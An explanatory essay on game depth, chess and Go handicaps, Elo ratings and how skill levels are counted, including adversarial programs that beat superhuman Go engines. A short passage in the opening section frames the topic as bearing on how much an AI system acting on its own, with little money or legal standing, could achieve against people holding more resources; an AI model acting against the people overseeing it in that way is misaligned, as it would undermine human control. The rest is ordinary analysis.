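# Game Depth and the Handicaps That Skill Can Overcome

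## Handicaps, ratings and the claim about deep games

On 29 November 2025 the chess program Leela Chess Zero played 17 slow games against titled players at a club in Jerusalem, starting each one without a rook. It won nine, drew five and lost three, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

A handicap, called odds in chess, is a disadvantage that a player accepts at the start of a game, usually to give a weaker opponent an even chance. The largest handicap a strong player can give and still have an even chance is therefore a rough measure of the gap in skill between the two. Some games seem to allow larger gaps than others. In noughts and crosses, two attentive children draw every time, and nobody can play much better than that. In chess and Go, a club player loses to a master, who loses to a champion, who now loses to an engine (a program that plays a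 board game). Players call such games deep, and the usual measure of game depth is the length of the longest line of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time.

### What the stronger player gives up

Each side in chess starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. Beginners learn to value a queen at 9, a rook at 5, a bishop or a knight at 3 and a pawn at 1. The king has no assigned value because losing it ends the game. A player who gives knight odds removes one of their own knights before the first move, then plays by the normal rules. Rook odds and queen odds work the same way. A player who gives a single pawn removes the f-pawn, which stands in front of the king's bishop, because removing any other pawn opens a line for a rook, bishop or queen, which partly makes up for the loss. Players can also combine odds, as in "queen for knight",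 where the stronger side removes its queen and the weaker side removes a knight. Other odds keep all the pieces on the board and give the weaker side extra moves at the start, more time on the clock, or a win if the game is drawn.

Textbook piece values are a poor guide to how much a missing piece matters at the start of a game. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran Leela in Jerusalem, argues that they describe the endgame, when few pieces remain and a rook has open lines to move along. At the start, the rooks stand in the corners behind their pawns and take many moves to come into play. Kaufman set the handicap of a missing f-pawn at 1 and estimated the other handicaps on that scale.

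| Missing piece | Schoolbook price | Kaufman's estimate at the start |
|---|---|---|
| f-pawn | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | about 3.0 |
| Bishop | 3 | about 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | about 4.0, perhaps slightly more |
| Queen | 9 | about 8.0 |

These are one expert's round numbers, and they rely on the results of his own program. Still, comparing handicaps by adding up points can mislead, because on this scale rook odds are much closer to knight odds than to odds of two knights.

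Go has a simpler system. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The weaker player takes Black and places extra stones, usually two to nine, before White's first move. The stones are identical, so the handicap increases in even steps, and amateur ranks match those steps, traditionally with one stone for each rank of difference. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, the stronger player removes pieces, as in Western chess.

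In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, chess masters often played for stakes and gave odds to persuade amateurs to bet. The odds also served as an early rating system, since clubs and masters sorted amateurs by the handicap they needed against a master. A "rook player" needed odds of a rook, and a "pawn and move player" needed a pawn and the first move.

### Elo ratings

Numbers have since replaced that ladder. Arpad Elo, a physics professor, began work on a rating system for the United States Chess Federation in 1959, and FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. A player's Elo rating means nothing alone; only differences between ratings do. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

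expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw half and a loss 0. Three values of D are worth working through.

- For D = 70, the exponent is −0.175, and 10 to that power is 0.668. The expected score is 1/1.668, or 0.60.
- For D = 200, the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to that power is 0.316. The expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76.
- For D = 400, the exponent is −1, and 10 to that power is 0.1. The expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91.

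An expected score combines wins and draws. A player who scores 0.60 may win 60 of every 100 games and lose 40, or win 20 and draw 80.

The formula also gives the ratio of the stronger player's expected points to the weaker player's, which is 10^(D/400). This ratio is 1.5 at 70 points, a little over 3 at 200 and exactly 10 at 400. Adding rating differences multiplies these ratios. If Anna scores 60% against Ben and Ben scores 60% against Carl, the formula puts Anna 140 points above Carl and predicts that she will score 69% against him. Ten such steps make 700 points and a predicted score of 98%. That prediction assumes that results between players close in rating determine the results between players far apart.

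The assumption is weakest for large rating gaps. Elo supposed that each player's form varies from game to game along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, and the formula above uses a slightly different curve. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* calls the formula a close approximation to the federation's official tables. The two curves nearly agree up to a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player's expected score is 0.92 under the bell curve and 0.91 under the formula. At 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is one point in 100 games under the formula and about one in 430 under the bell curve. Large handicaps can correspond to gaps of that size, but players so far apart seldom meet on even terms, so there are few games to show which curve is right.

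FIDE (2023) describes the scale in its rating regulations as arbitrary, with classes 200 points wide, so its zero could be set anywhere. A strong club player is conventionally rated about 2000. A FIDE Master needs a rating of 2300, International Masters and grandmasters must at some point have reached at least 2400 and 2500 respectively, and the best humans reach about 2800. After each game, the system subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant, K, and adds the result to the rating (ChessBase, *The Elo rating system*). With K at 10, a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains 7.6 points. FIDE estimates that a rating turns over completely in about 75 games at that setting and in about 30 with K at 25.

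### Performance ratings

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the rating at which a player's expected score would equal their actual score. This performance rating estimates a player's strength from a single event instead of a whole career. It is the usual way to express how well an engine did with a piece missing.

Leela played 31 games at rook odds in Jerusalem, including those against untitled opponents, and scored 22 points from 18 wins and 8 draws, which is 0.71 of the maximum. Under the formula, that score corresponds to a rating difference of 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 0.71/0.29, or about 155 points. The opponents averaged 2166, so Leela's performance rating without a rook was 2166 + 155 = 2321. With all its pieces, the program plays far above any human.

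Thirty-one games give only a rough estimate of the rating difference. The standard error on a score like this is about seven percentage points, or roughly 60 rating points either way, and a range one could be fairly confident in is twice as wide. A perfect score gives no estimate at all, because no finite rating difference predicts it. FIDE enters a notional 800 in that case.

A performance rating also depends on the pool of players used to calculate it. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), also by Kaufman, describes a public challenge in which Leela gave queen for knight to titled players in fast online games. For the same set of games, he calculated performance ratings of 2614 on FIDE's list for slow chess, 2582 on FIDE's list for blitz, 2860 on the website Lichess and 3036 on the website Chess.com. The opponents had different ratings in each pool, so performance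 ratings from different pools cannot be compared directly.

Ratings make it possible to measure a handicap without relying on textbook piece values. The rating value of a handicap is the rating difference at which it makes the contest even. Suppose a player rated 2500 starts without a knight against opponents rated 2000 and scores exactly half. The knight is then worth 500 points between those two levels, but it may be worth more or less between others.

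### Thinking time

The same two players can get very different results depending on the clock. A classical chess game lasts hours. The 2026 world championship match gives each side two hours, then another 30 minutes from move 41 with 30 seconds added for every move, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026). FIDE classifies faster games by adding the starting time to 60 times the increment, the seconds a player gains per move. A total of more than 10 and less than 60 minutes is rapid, and more than 3 and up to 10 minutes is blitz. Under the regulations of FIDE (2025), the World Rapid Championship uses 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, a total of 25 minutes. Bullet games allow about a minute a side.

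Extra time helps the player receiving odds more than one might guess. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Kaufman first set the limit at three minutes with no increment, and later added one second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the increment added over a minute to the original three. Leela's performance rating was more than a hundred points higher at the faster settings. Part of that difference must be due to practice, since most of the slower games came after the players had faced the program at the faster speed.

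At blitz speed, even the best players struggle against Leela when they have an extra rook. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Leela, playing without a rook, beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, by 9.5 to 4.5, although Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman estimates that humans gain about 600 rating points from blitz to classical speed when a rook is missing, against a usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess. The extra 100 may be too much. Twelve of the 17 people who played Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and Kaufman thinks the field was better than its ratings. If so, Leela played better there than 2321 suggests, and the gap between the two speeds is smaller. Either way, a rating value for a handicap is incomplete without a time control.

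### Perfect play

A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the result they can get against the best replies. For chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, computers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and stored whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a program can play these positions perfectly by looking up the answer. Nobody has done this for the whole game, but most experts expect that two perfect players would draw from the normal starting position, and that a perfect player with an extra rook would beat anyone.

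A player who gives rook odds starts in a lost position. The opponent always has at least one move that keeps the win, so the stronger player cannot force a draw or a win. To lose, the opponent must either make one mistake that turns a won position into a lost one, or make at least two, the first turning a win into a draw and the second a draw into a loss. Skill can therefore overcome a handicap only when the opponent is liable to squander the advantage, and players far from perfect play squander more.

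In a lost position, every move loses against the best replies, so perfect play gives no reason to prefer one move to another. Some of these moves, however, are much harder to punish. One contributor to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* discusses a lost position with two defences. One gives up a rook for nothing, and any opponent will take it. The other allows a forced checkmate, but the opponent has to see it, and one who misses it still has to find a couple of good moves. The contributor would play the second without hesitation, because a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance. A player who gives large odds spends much of the game making such choices.

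### The claim

One claim is that the deeper a game is, the larger the handicap a stronger player can give and still win. Another extends this to wars, markets and political campaigns, where the sides also start with unequal means. An AI system acting on its own might begin with little money, few machines and no legal standing. If depth lets skill make up for a lack of resources, then the depth of these contests affects how much such a system could achieve against people who hold far more.

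The first proposition could be true and the second false if real contests are shallow or mostly settled by chance. The first could also be false on its own. A long line of players, each beating the next, shows how reliably small differences in skill decide games when both sides start level. It doesn't show whether skill can overcome a handicap such as starting a rook down.

Rating lists for chess, Go and other games show how many levels of skill people and programs have reached. Experiments with engines measure how much a missing piece matters at different strengths, and humans have now played more than a million games against versions of Leela playing at odds. Go and shogi players have used handicaps for centuries. Estimates of how far the best humans fall short of perfect play indicate how much room for error is left, and statistics from poker and sport separate skill from luck. The records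 for war, business, forecasting and persuasion are messier, and no two of those contests start from the same position.

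## How game depth is defined and where the definition fails

The idea of counting levels of skill comes from backgammon. People often asked Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, how much of the game is luck, but he could think of no experiment that could distinguish 80% from 90%. In a short article for the magazine *Inside Backgammon*, he suggested instead counting the steps from the best player in the world down to an absolute beginner, where each player beats the next 75% of the time. This count is the game's "complexity number", which he roughly estimated at 14 for chess and 40 for Go. The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) is a lightly edited reprint of the article. Later papers date the original, which appeared in the magazine's second volume, to 1980. That is probably a mistake, because Robertie edited the magazine from 1991 to 1998, according to The Gammon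 Press.

Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, turned the procedure into a definition. The depth of a game for a set S of players is the size of the largest group p₁, p₂, …, pₙ in S such that each player wins with probability at least 60% against the next. This counts players where Robertie counted steps, so a line with 15 steps has depth 16. Depth also depends on S, so chess has one depth among the members of a club, a larger one among all humans and a larger one again if engines are included.

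Measuring depth requires a convention for counting draws. Suppose two strong chess players draw 80 games out of 100, and the better one wins 12 of the other 20. That player wins 12% of all games and 60% of the games that produce a winner, and scores 52% if a draw counts as half a win. Bray's 1995 newspaper column, in *Backgammon*, popularised Robertie's method with steps of 70–75%, and a copy of it in the Usenet thread *Which game is more skillful* (1999) includes a remark that the percentage leaves out draws. If draws are left out, the two players are a full level apart with 60% steps, although their ratings differ by only 14 points. Elo ratings count a draw as half a win, as do the conversions below.

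### From levels to rating points

A whole number of levels is too coarse to compare two similar games, so Cauwet and colleagues also define playing-level complexity, the Elo rating of the strongest player in the set minus the rating of the weakest. Solving the expected-score formula for the rating difference D, as for a performance rating, links this figure to depth:

D = −400 × log₁₀(1/E − 1), where E is the expected score.

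For E = 0.60, D is 70.4 points. Dividing the playing-level complexity by 70.4, rounding down and adding one gives the depth.

The threshold is arbitrary, and the count depends heavily on it. Besides the 60% and 75% versions, *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) sets a level at 73.1% because this makes the algebra simplest. The table applies each threshold to a span of 2800 points, from Robertie's notional chess beginner at zero to a world champion.

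| Threshold | Rating points per level | Full levels in 2800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (Cauwet and colleagues) | 70.4 | 39 |
| 70% (the lower end of Bray's range) | 147.2 | 19 |
| 73.1% (Jerdee and Newman) | 173.7 | 16 |
| 75% (Robertie) | 190.8 | 14 |

The same chess players therefore form 14 levels or 39, depending on the threshold. Published figures often mix thresholds. Cauwet and colleagues cite Robertie's figure of 40 for Go to support their own estimate of 40, but his steps are 2.7 times as long as theirs, so 40 of them would make about 108 steps at 60%. They also give 9 by 9 Go a depth of 14 based on a 2200-point span, although their own formula gives 32 for that span.

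The conversion assumes that the set contains a player at every strength, and an experiment by Cauwet and colleagues shows how a gap can distort the result. They ran versions of a single Go program, each allowed 50 more trial continuations per move than the one below it, at Killall-Go, a variant in which White wins by keeping any stone alive. With ten versions and four handicap stones, the playing-level complexity was 774 points. Adding an eleventh version raised it to 1191, because that version beat the tenth very easily. The conversion counts this increase as almost six levels, although only one player was added.

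The definition also assumes that the Elo formula holds across large gaps in strength. If it did, the rating differences between neighbouring players would add up to the difference measured in a direct match between the strongest and the weakest. Cauwet and colleagues found that the two figures differed in their experiments, and they conclude that the Elo model describes large differences in strength poorly. They recommend using the sum, which stays closer to depth. That is sensible for measuring depth, but a handicap match usually pairs players who are far apart, where the sum is least reliable.

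### Contests that come out too deep

Cauwet and colleagues were themselves the first to list absurd results of the definition. In the contest "who is older?", nobody makes a decision or learns anything, but the older person always wins, so the whole population forms one long line and the contest is far deeper than chess. The same is true of comparing bank account numbers. A commenter on the forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* makes the same point about height, which has a depth of about seven billion if the measuring instruments are good enough.

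Cauwet and colleagues' other counterexample works inside real games. Suppose players can use their early moves to signal a number, for instance by placing Go stones in a coded pattern, Black at the top of the board and White at the bottom. Each player signals its own number, reads the opponent's, and resigns if the opponent's is smaller. Player 1 then beats player 2, player 2 beats player 3, and so on. With b bits of signalling there are 2^b such players, so ten bits give 1024 levels, even though all the players are very weak at Go. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that depth makes no sense unless one restricts the set of players.

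The forum post adds two cases with ordinary players. In deca-chess, two people play ten games of chess, and whoever wins more games wins the match. In coin-chess, they flip a three-sided coin. One side gives the win to the first player, another to the second, and if the third comes up, they play a game of chess to decide. Both contests require the same knowledge as chess, but their depths differ a great deal. Leaving aside draws in single games, a player who wins 54% of chess games scores 60% at deca-chess, so a level spans about 29 points of chess rating. To score 60% at coin-chess, a player must win 80% of the chess games, so a level spans 241 points. Over the 2800-point span, the same people form about 98 levels at deca-chess, 39 at chess and 11 at coin-chess. With Robertie's 75% threshold, coin-chess has no levels at all, because even someone who never loses at chess scores only two thirds.

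### Repairs

Robertie saw part of this problem and compared contests that last four to five hours: one tournament game of chess, a 25-point match of backgammon, or a best-of-five series of Scrabble. This rule excludes deca-chess because it takes too long, but the four-hour length is a convention, and a different length would change every number on his list. A commenter on the forum post suggests ranking games by rating range per unit of time. Simply dividing the range by time would overcorrect, because deca-chess lasts ten times as long as chess but widens the range only about two and a half times. One would first have to work out how the range grows with the number of games. The post's author agrees that the idea deals with deca-chess but doubts that it deals with coin-chess. An hour of coin-chess may contain as much chess as an hour of chess, but the coin flips in between still add chance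 to the result.

The author proposes measuring depth by effort. People would play long matches, sometimes half-heartedly and sometimes as hard as they can, and the gap between their slack and best results would be the unit. Depth would be the number of these units between the worst player and the best. By this measure, chess, deca-chess and coin-chess are equally deep. Height remains a problem, though, because nobody grows taller by trying, so the unit is close to zero and the count is enormous. The measure would also be awkward to carry out, since it relies on people slacking by a consistent amount when told to.

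A related proposal measures depth by computation instead of human effort, using how soon an engine's rating levels off as its thinking time increases. It assumes that extra thinking time keeps helping for longer in deeper games. This measure assigns no depth to contests of height or birth date, where thinking doesn't help. But it still infers ratings from win probabilities, so deciding some games by coin flip also flattens the curve.

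Jerdee and Newman offer the most direct treatment of luck. In their model the probability that one competitor beats another is

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βs)),

where s is the difference in strength, scaled so that a typical pair is a distance of 1 apart. The parameter α is the share of contests that pure chance decides, and β is the number of 73% levels between a typical pair. Coin-chess is this model with α equal to two thirds, so a good fit would recover the same β as for chess. In practice the fit is hard to make. When most contestants are close in strength, a game with much luck and a game with few levels produce nearly the same results, and Jerdee and Newman could not pin down α for any of the six sports and games they studied. One would need many lopsided contests to see whether the favourite's winning rate levels off below 100%.

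Using a typical pair instead of the best and worst players also removes a bias, since the gap between best and worst grows as more people join the sample. But β still depends on who competes. It was 1.17 for online chess players and about 100 for captive hyenas contesting dominance. Jerdee and Newman suspect that the sports and games score low because people prefer to play near-equals, so they call β the "depth of competition" rather than the "depth of game". Their model still gives deca-chess a higher β than chess and sets no limit on β for height.

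The signalling players remain, and only restricting the set of players can remove them. Human rating lists do this automatically, because people who join them want to win. Designers who test new games on software instead fix a panel of programs and measure depth as the gap between the strong and weak ones. *Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents* (2017) applies this method to variants of a simple two-player game. The measured depth then depends on the panel as much as on the game. Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues accept this in *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* and hold that depth is mostly relative to whoever is playing. They cite Lantz and co-authors for the contrary view that depth is an objective, measurable property of a game. The counterexamples favour Stephenson and colleagues, at least for any definition that counts players.

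### Strength that runs in circles

The 60% rule compares each player only with the next one in line. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, another scissors and the third paper. The game has depth 3 because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, even though paper, at the bottom of the line, beats rock at the top. Ratings cannot represent such a cycle because they place everyone on a single scale.

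Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, asked how common cycles are in real games. They picture a game's possible strategies as an upright spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the number of cycles among strategies of about that strength. The upper end is narrow because few strategies are close to perfect. The lower end is narrow because losing to everybody also takes some precision. The middle is wide because it contains many styles that counter one another, such as openings that do well against some replies and badly against others.

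Czarnecki and colleagues prove part of this with a signalling trick. Call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send n bits before a win or a loss becomes impossible. Each of 2^n strategies sends its own number, reads the opponent's, looks up the pair in a fixed table, and then plays to win or to lose according to the table. The table can hold any pattern of results, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies with any pattern of results. Go allows at least 1000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The paper notes that humans are unlikely to play any of these strategies, and that the theorem doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

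They studied the shape experimentally. They generated about 1000 players for each of a range of games, using standard search programs that looked ahead by different amounts and including some that tried to lose. After recording the results of every pairing, they found the mixture of players that no single player could beat on average, set its members aside as one cluster, and repeated the search on the rest. In all nine real games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and small among the weakest and strongest players. Games that theorists had invented for study, such as Blotto, did not show this pattern.

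These players came from a few families of programs, and the Go board in the test was 3 by 3, so the result alone is weak evidence about people. But human games show the same shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports it in games from two chess websites, with clusters never much larger than 50. *JiangJun* (2023) reports it in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among players who win between 40% and 60% of their games. If this pattern holds, ranking players in a single line summarizes their strength fairly well near the top and less well in the middle.

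### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

The strongest Go programs are an exception to the rule that cycles become rarer near the top. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4096 positions examined per move, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Amateurs, who lose to KataGo, complete the cycle because they easily beat the adversary, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes.

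The adversary lures KataGo into building a group of stones that forms a closed loop. KataGo misjudges how safe the group is, and the adversary surrounds and captures it. A novice can learn to avoid this after a short explanation. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it. More search only partly fixes the problem, since the adversary can still beat KataGo when KataGo examines ten million positions a move.

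In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to repair the fault and trained new adversaries against each.

- KataGo's developer had been adding ring positions to the program's training since December 2022. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 positions per move. Another found a new trick that has nothing to do with rings and won 91% against the December 2023 version at 512 positions.
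- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already met. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
- A program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, fell to ring attacks as well.

The defences did make attacks harder, and the new adversaries rarely matched the original 97% win rate at high search settings. No later work appears to have reported a defence that works against newly trained adversaries. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training, because a program that plays almost entirely against copies of itself seldom meets the positions it misjudges.

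### From depth to handicaps

If the Elo formula holds, a depth figure with a known threshold limits the handicaps that skill can overcome. When the strongest and weakest players in a set are 2800 points apart, no player in the set can overcome a handicap worth more than 2800 points against another. The definition doesn't give a rating value for any particular handicap, such as a missing rook.

Deca-chess and coin-chess show that a game's depth is only loosely connected to the handicaps that skill can overcome. Suppose rook odds make two chess players exactly even. They are then also even over ten games at those odds, and in a coin flip followed by one such game. The largest handicap the stronger player can give is therefore the same in all three contests, though the depth is about 98 for deca-chess, 39 for chess and 11 for coin-chess. In the height contest, hundreds of millions of people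 are between 170 and 175 centimetres tall, and a five-centimetre platform lets the shortest of them match the tallest.

Cycles also make the handicap a player needs depend on the particular opponent. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, took two handicap stones and beat KataGo two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The adversary that lost to amateurs needed no handicap stones to beat the version of KataGo it trained against.

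## Rating records: how many skill levels chess, Go and other games have

Most published counts of skill levels go back to Robertie's article, but the people who quote it disagree about its numbers. Cauwet and colleagues credit it for some of their estimates, yet they give chess 16 levels instead of 14 and backgammon 4 instead of 8. The magazine issue doesn't seem to be online. The best substitutes are the reprint at The Gammon Press and Bray's column, published 19 years earlier. In the copy posted to Perry's Usenet thread, Bray says he reproduced most of the article with Robertie's permission. The two versions agree on every game they share except poker, which has 10 levels in the column. In the reprint, Robertie gives it 8 and counts only two-player no-limit hold'em.

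In his 1990 book *Ways of Thinking*, the Hungarian author László Mérő made his own counts of the 75% steps from a typical adult beginner to the human world champion. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, gave Mérő's figures from memory in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014).

| Game | Robertie (75% steps) | Mérő, as Regan recalls (75% steps) | Cauwet and colleagues (nominally 60%) |
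|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40 | 25 | at least 40 |
| Chess | 14 | 11 | at least 16 |
| Chinese chess | – | – | at least 14 |
| Go on a 9 by 9 board | – | – | at least 14 |
| Shogi | – | 14 | at least 11 |
| Bridge | – | 11 | – |
| Scrabble | 10 | – | – |
| League of Legends (a team video game) | – | – | at least 10 |
| Checkers | 8 | 10 | at least 8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | 10 | at least 4 |
| Magic: The Gathering (a card game) | – | – | 3 or 4 |
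| Poker | 10, later 8 | – | 1 or 2 |

The best-known number in the table, 40 for Go, has the weakest basis. Of the games on his list, Robertie says he has real experience only in chess, backgammon and hold'em, so his figure for Go is an outsider's guess. He extrapolated his backgammon figure from rating systems down to beginners, for a match to 25 points. Cauwet and colleagues give a lower figure for backgammon without specifying a match length, and a shorter match would explain the difference. Their poker estimate comes from posts on a mailing list about Go programs.

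Several of Cauwet and colleagues' other figures fit 75% steps better than 60% steps. They base their estimate for Chinese chess on one leading player's rating of 2683. Dividing that by 190.8, the width of a 75% step, gives 14, while dividing by 70.4, the width of a 60% step, gives 38. Sixteen levels of chess at 60% would cover only 1056 points, roughly the distance from an ordinary club player to the world's best. Cauwet and colleagues present these figures as lower bounds, so they aren't wrong, but they are a poor basis for ranking games.

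### Ravera's count for Go

One estimate comes with enough detail to check. S. Ravera posted it to a French Go mailing list, and Cauwet and colleagues reproduce it. Ravera used the rating scale of EGF, the European Go Federation. Amateur ranks in Go run down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. On the European scale, 20 kyu stood at 100 points, 1 kyu at 2000 and 1 dan at 2100, and nobody could fall below 100. Ravera placed the best players, at 9 dan, at 2900. He then took from the federation's database the rating gap that makes one player a 75% favourite:

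| Ranks | Gap for a 75% chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 20 to 6 kyu | 400 points |
| 5 to 3 kyu | 300 points |
| 2 kyu to 3 dan | 200 points |
| 4 to 6 dan | 100 points |

The gap shrinks because strong players are more consistent. Ravera climbed from 20 kyu in steps of about these sizes, stopping only at whole ranks, and reached 16, 12, 8, 4 and 1 kyu, then 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 dan. With the 20 kyu beginner, that makes 13 classes of player. To convert this to 60% steps, Cauwet and colleagues multiplied 13 by 2.7 and got 35. They should have multiplied the 12 steps between the classes and then added one, which gives 33. But they considered 35 too low because Ravera had rounded to whole ranks, and they raised the estimate to 40 using other ratings from a Go website.

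Under the federation's own formula at the time, a 6 kyu player needed a lead of only about 140 points to be a 75% favourite, whereas Ravera's figure is 400. Counting 60% steps from 100 to 2900 with the federation's formula gives about 59 levels. A poster in the forum thread *Playing other abstract board games?* used the same formula with 65% steps and got 40 to 48 levels for Go, compared with about 26 for chess.

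### Go today

In April 2021 the federation replaced its formula. An official's email in the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* explains that ratings had been drifting downwards for years and that Dave de Vos had proposed a new calculation. Under the new formula, the odds that a player rated r beats a player rated s are

((3300 − s) / (3300 − r))⁷ to 1.

In Elo terms, a rank is worth about 30 points at 30 kyu and about 70 at 5 kyu, which matches the curve that one forum member plotted in *2021 Rating and rank adjustments*. A 60% favourite has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the number of 60% steps between two players is

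7 × log((3300 − s) / (3300 − r)) / log 1.5.

For Ravera's span, s is 100 and r is 2900, so the fraction is 3200/400, or 8. The formula then gives 35.9 steps, which makes 36 levels. Ravera's rough figures were therefore much closer to the current formula than the official formula of his day was.

His end points also need updating. The 2021 reform lowered the floor from 20 to 30 kyu, which is −900 on the same scale, and the federation provisionally places a 9-dan professional, the highest rank, at 2940. The best professionals seldom play in Europe, so 2940 is a convention rather than a measured rating. There are 38 levels between 20 kyu and 2940, or 43 if the count starts at 30 kyu.

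The number of levels depends far more on the top of the scale than on the bottom. If the best professionals belong at 3000 instead of 2940, the count rises by three levels, while the same 60 points at 20 kyu add a third of a level. About half of the levels lie above 1 dan, the rank of a strong club player. The formula has no meaning at 3300 or above, so it can't rate arbitrarily strong players.

This recount is consistent with Cauwet and colleagues' figure of 40 but not with Robertie's. At Robertie's 75% threshold, the range from 30 kyu to a top professional contains fewer than 16 steps, whereas he counted 40 and Mérő counted 25.

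### Chess today

Chess ratings are already on the Elo scale, so counting skill levels only requires choosing the top and bottom ratings. Magnus Carlsen led the FIDE list in January 2026 with 2840 points, according to RIA Novosti's *Непомнящий прибавил позицию в рейтинге FIDE* (2026). By December he was down to 2804 but still first, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). FIDE has listed nobody below 1400 since March 2024. The range in December was therefore 1404 points, which is 19.9 steps of 70.4 points, or 20 levels. Carlsen's January rating gives 21 levels.

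A player rated 1400 is no beginner, however, and the choice of the weakest player changes the count more than anything else.

| Weakest player counted | Rating | Levels up to 2804 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on FIDE's list | 1400 | 20 |
| Lowest on FIDE's list before March 2024 | 1000 | 26 |
| Young adult beginner, by Regan's estimate | 600 | 32 |
| Lowest possible rating in the United States, mostly for schoolchildren | 100 | 39 |
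| Robertie's notional beginner | 0 | 40 |

American and FIDE ratings come from different pools, so the row for the United States is approximate. The counts give little support to the usual belief that Go is far deeper than chess. If a 20-kyu Go player corresponds to Regan's beginner, Go has 38 levels and chess has 32. If both counts start from someone who has just learned the rules, Go has about 43 and chess about 40. Nobody knows exactly which Go rank corresponds to which chess rating, and a shift of a few hundred points would reverse the order or double the gap, depending on the direction.

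### Adding the engines

In his post, Regan rated the chess engine Komodo at about 3300 in 2014. That is 496 points above Carlsen's rating in December 2026, or seven more levels. Engines have improved a great deal since 2014, so seven is too few, but replacing 3300 with the top rating on a current engine list would give false precision.

The FIDE list rates humans on games against other humans, while lists such as CCRL, which Regan used, rate engines on games against other engines. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction on the engine list, so only games between humans and engines can fix the distance between the two lists. The best humans have largely stopped playing engines on even terms, so a few draws can change the estimate a lot. Regan calculates that if a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine and loses the rest, the engine scores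 99% and its rating on the human scale can't exceed about 3600. For the engine to reach 4000, the human could draw only one game in 500. A rating of 3600 would put the engine 11 levels above Carlsen.

Draws also narrow the gaps between engines on engine rating lists. In the final of a major engine championship in 2014, Komodo beat Stockfish by 33.5 to 30.5. Only 11 of the 64 games had a winner, and Komodo won seven of them. That is 64%, which puts Komodo a full level above Stockfish if draws are left out. With draws counted as half points, Komodo scored 52%, a lead of 16 rating points, or less than a quarter of a level.

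An engine's strength also depends on its hardware. Regan estimated that Komodo would lose 100 to 250 points, or between one and four levels, on a laptop or smartphone. He also estimated that doubling an engine's speed adds around 30 points, down from 50 a decade earlier. At that rate, running a program five times as fast raises it by one level, so anyone with enough machines can add levels without writing a better program.

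The forum thread *Revised European go ratings* (2017) gives a rough estimate for Go. A contributor converted the ratings that DeepMind had published for its program AlphaGo to a proposed European scale. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 came out at 12-dan professional, a rank that doesn't exist. If the professional grades continued upwards at 30 points each, that rank would correspond to a rating of 3030, or five levels above the nominal 9 dan. Later programs are stronger.

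### What else moves the figure

Organisers' rules also affect the top of a rating list. In the autumn of 2025, FIDE stopped Hikaru Nakamura from earning 0.8 points for each win against opponents rated more than 400 points below him. Under the new rule he scored 5.5 out of 6 at a festival in Canada and lost 3.4 points, according to Sportal.bg's *Винсент Каймер за първи път влезе в топ 5 на световната ранглиста* (2025). The European Go reform changed the ratings of a whole population of players at once. A player with 1992 points was moved to 2068 and could enter the next tournament a rank higher without having played a game.

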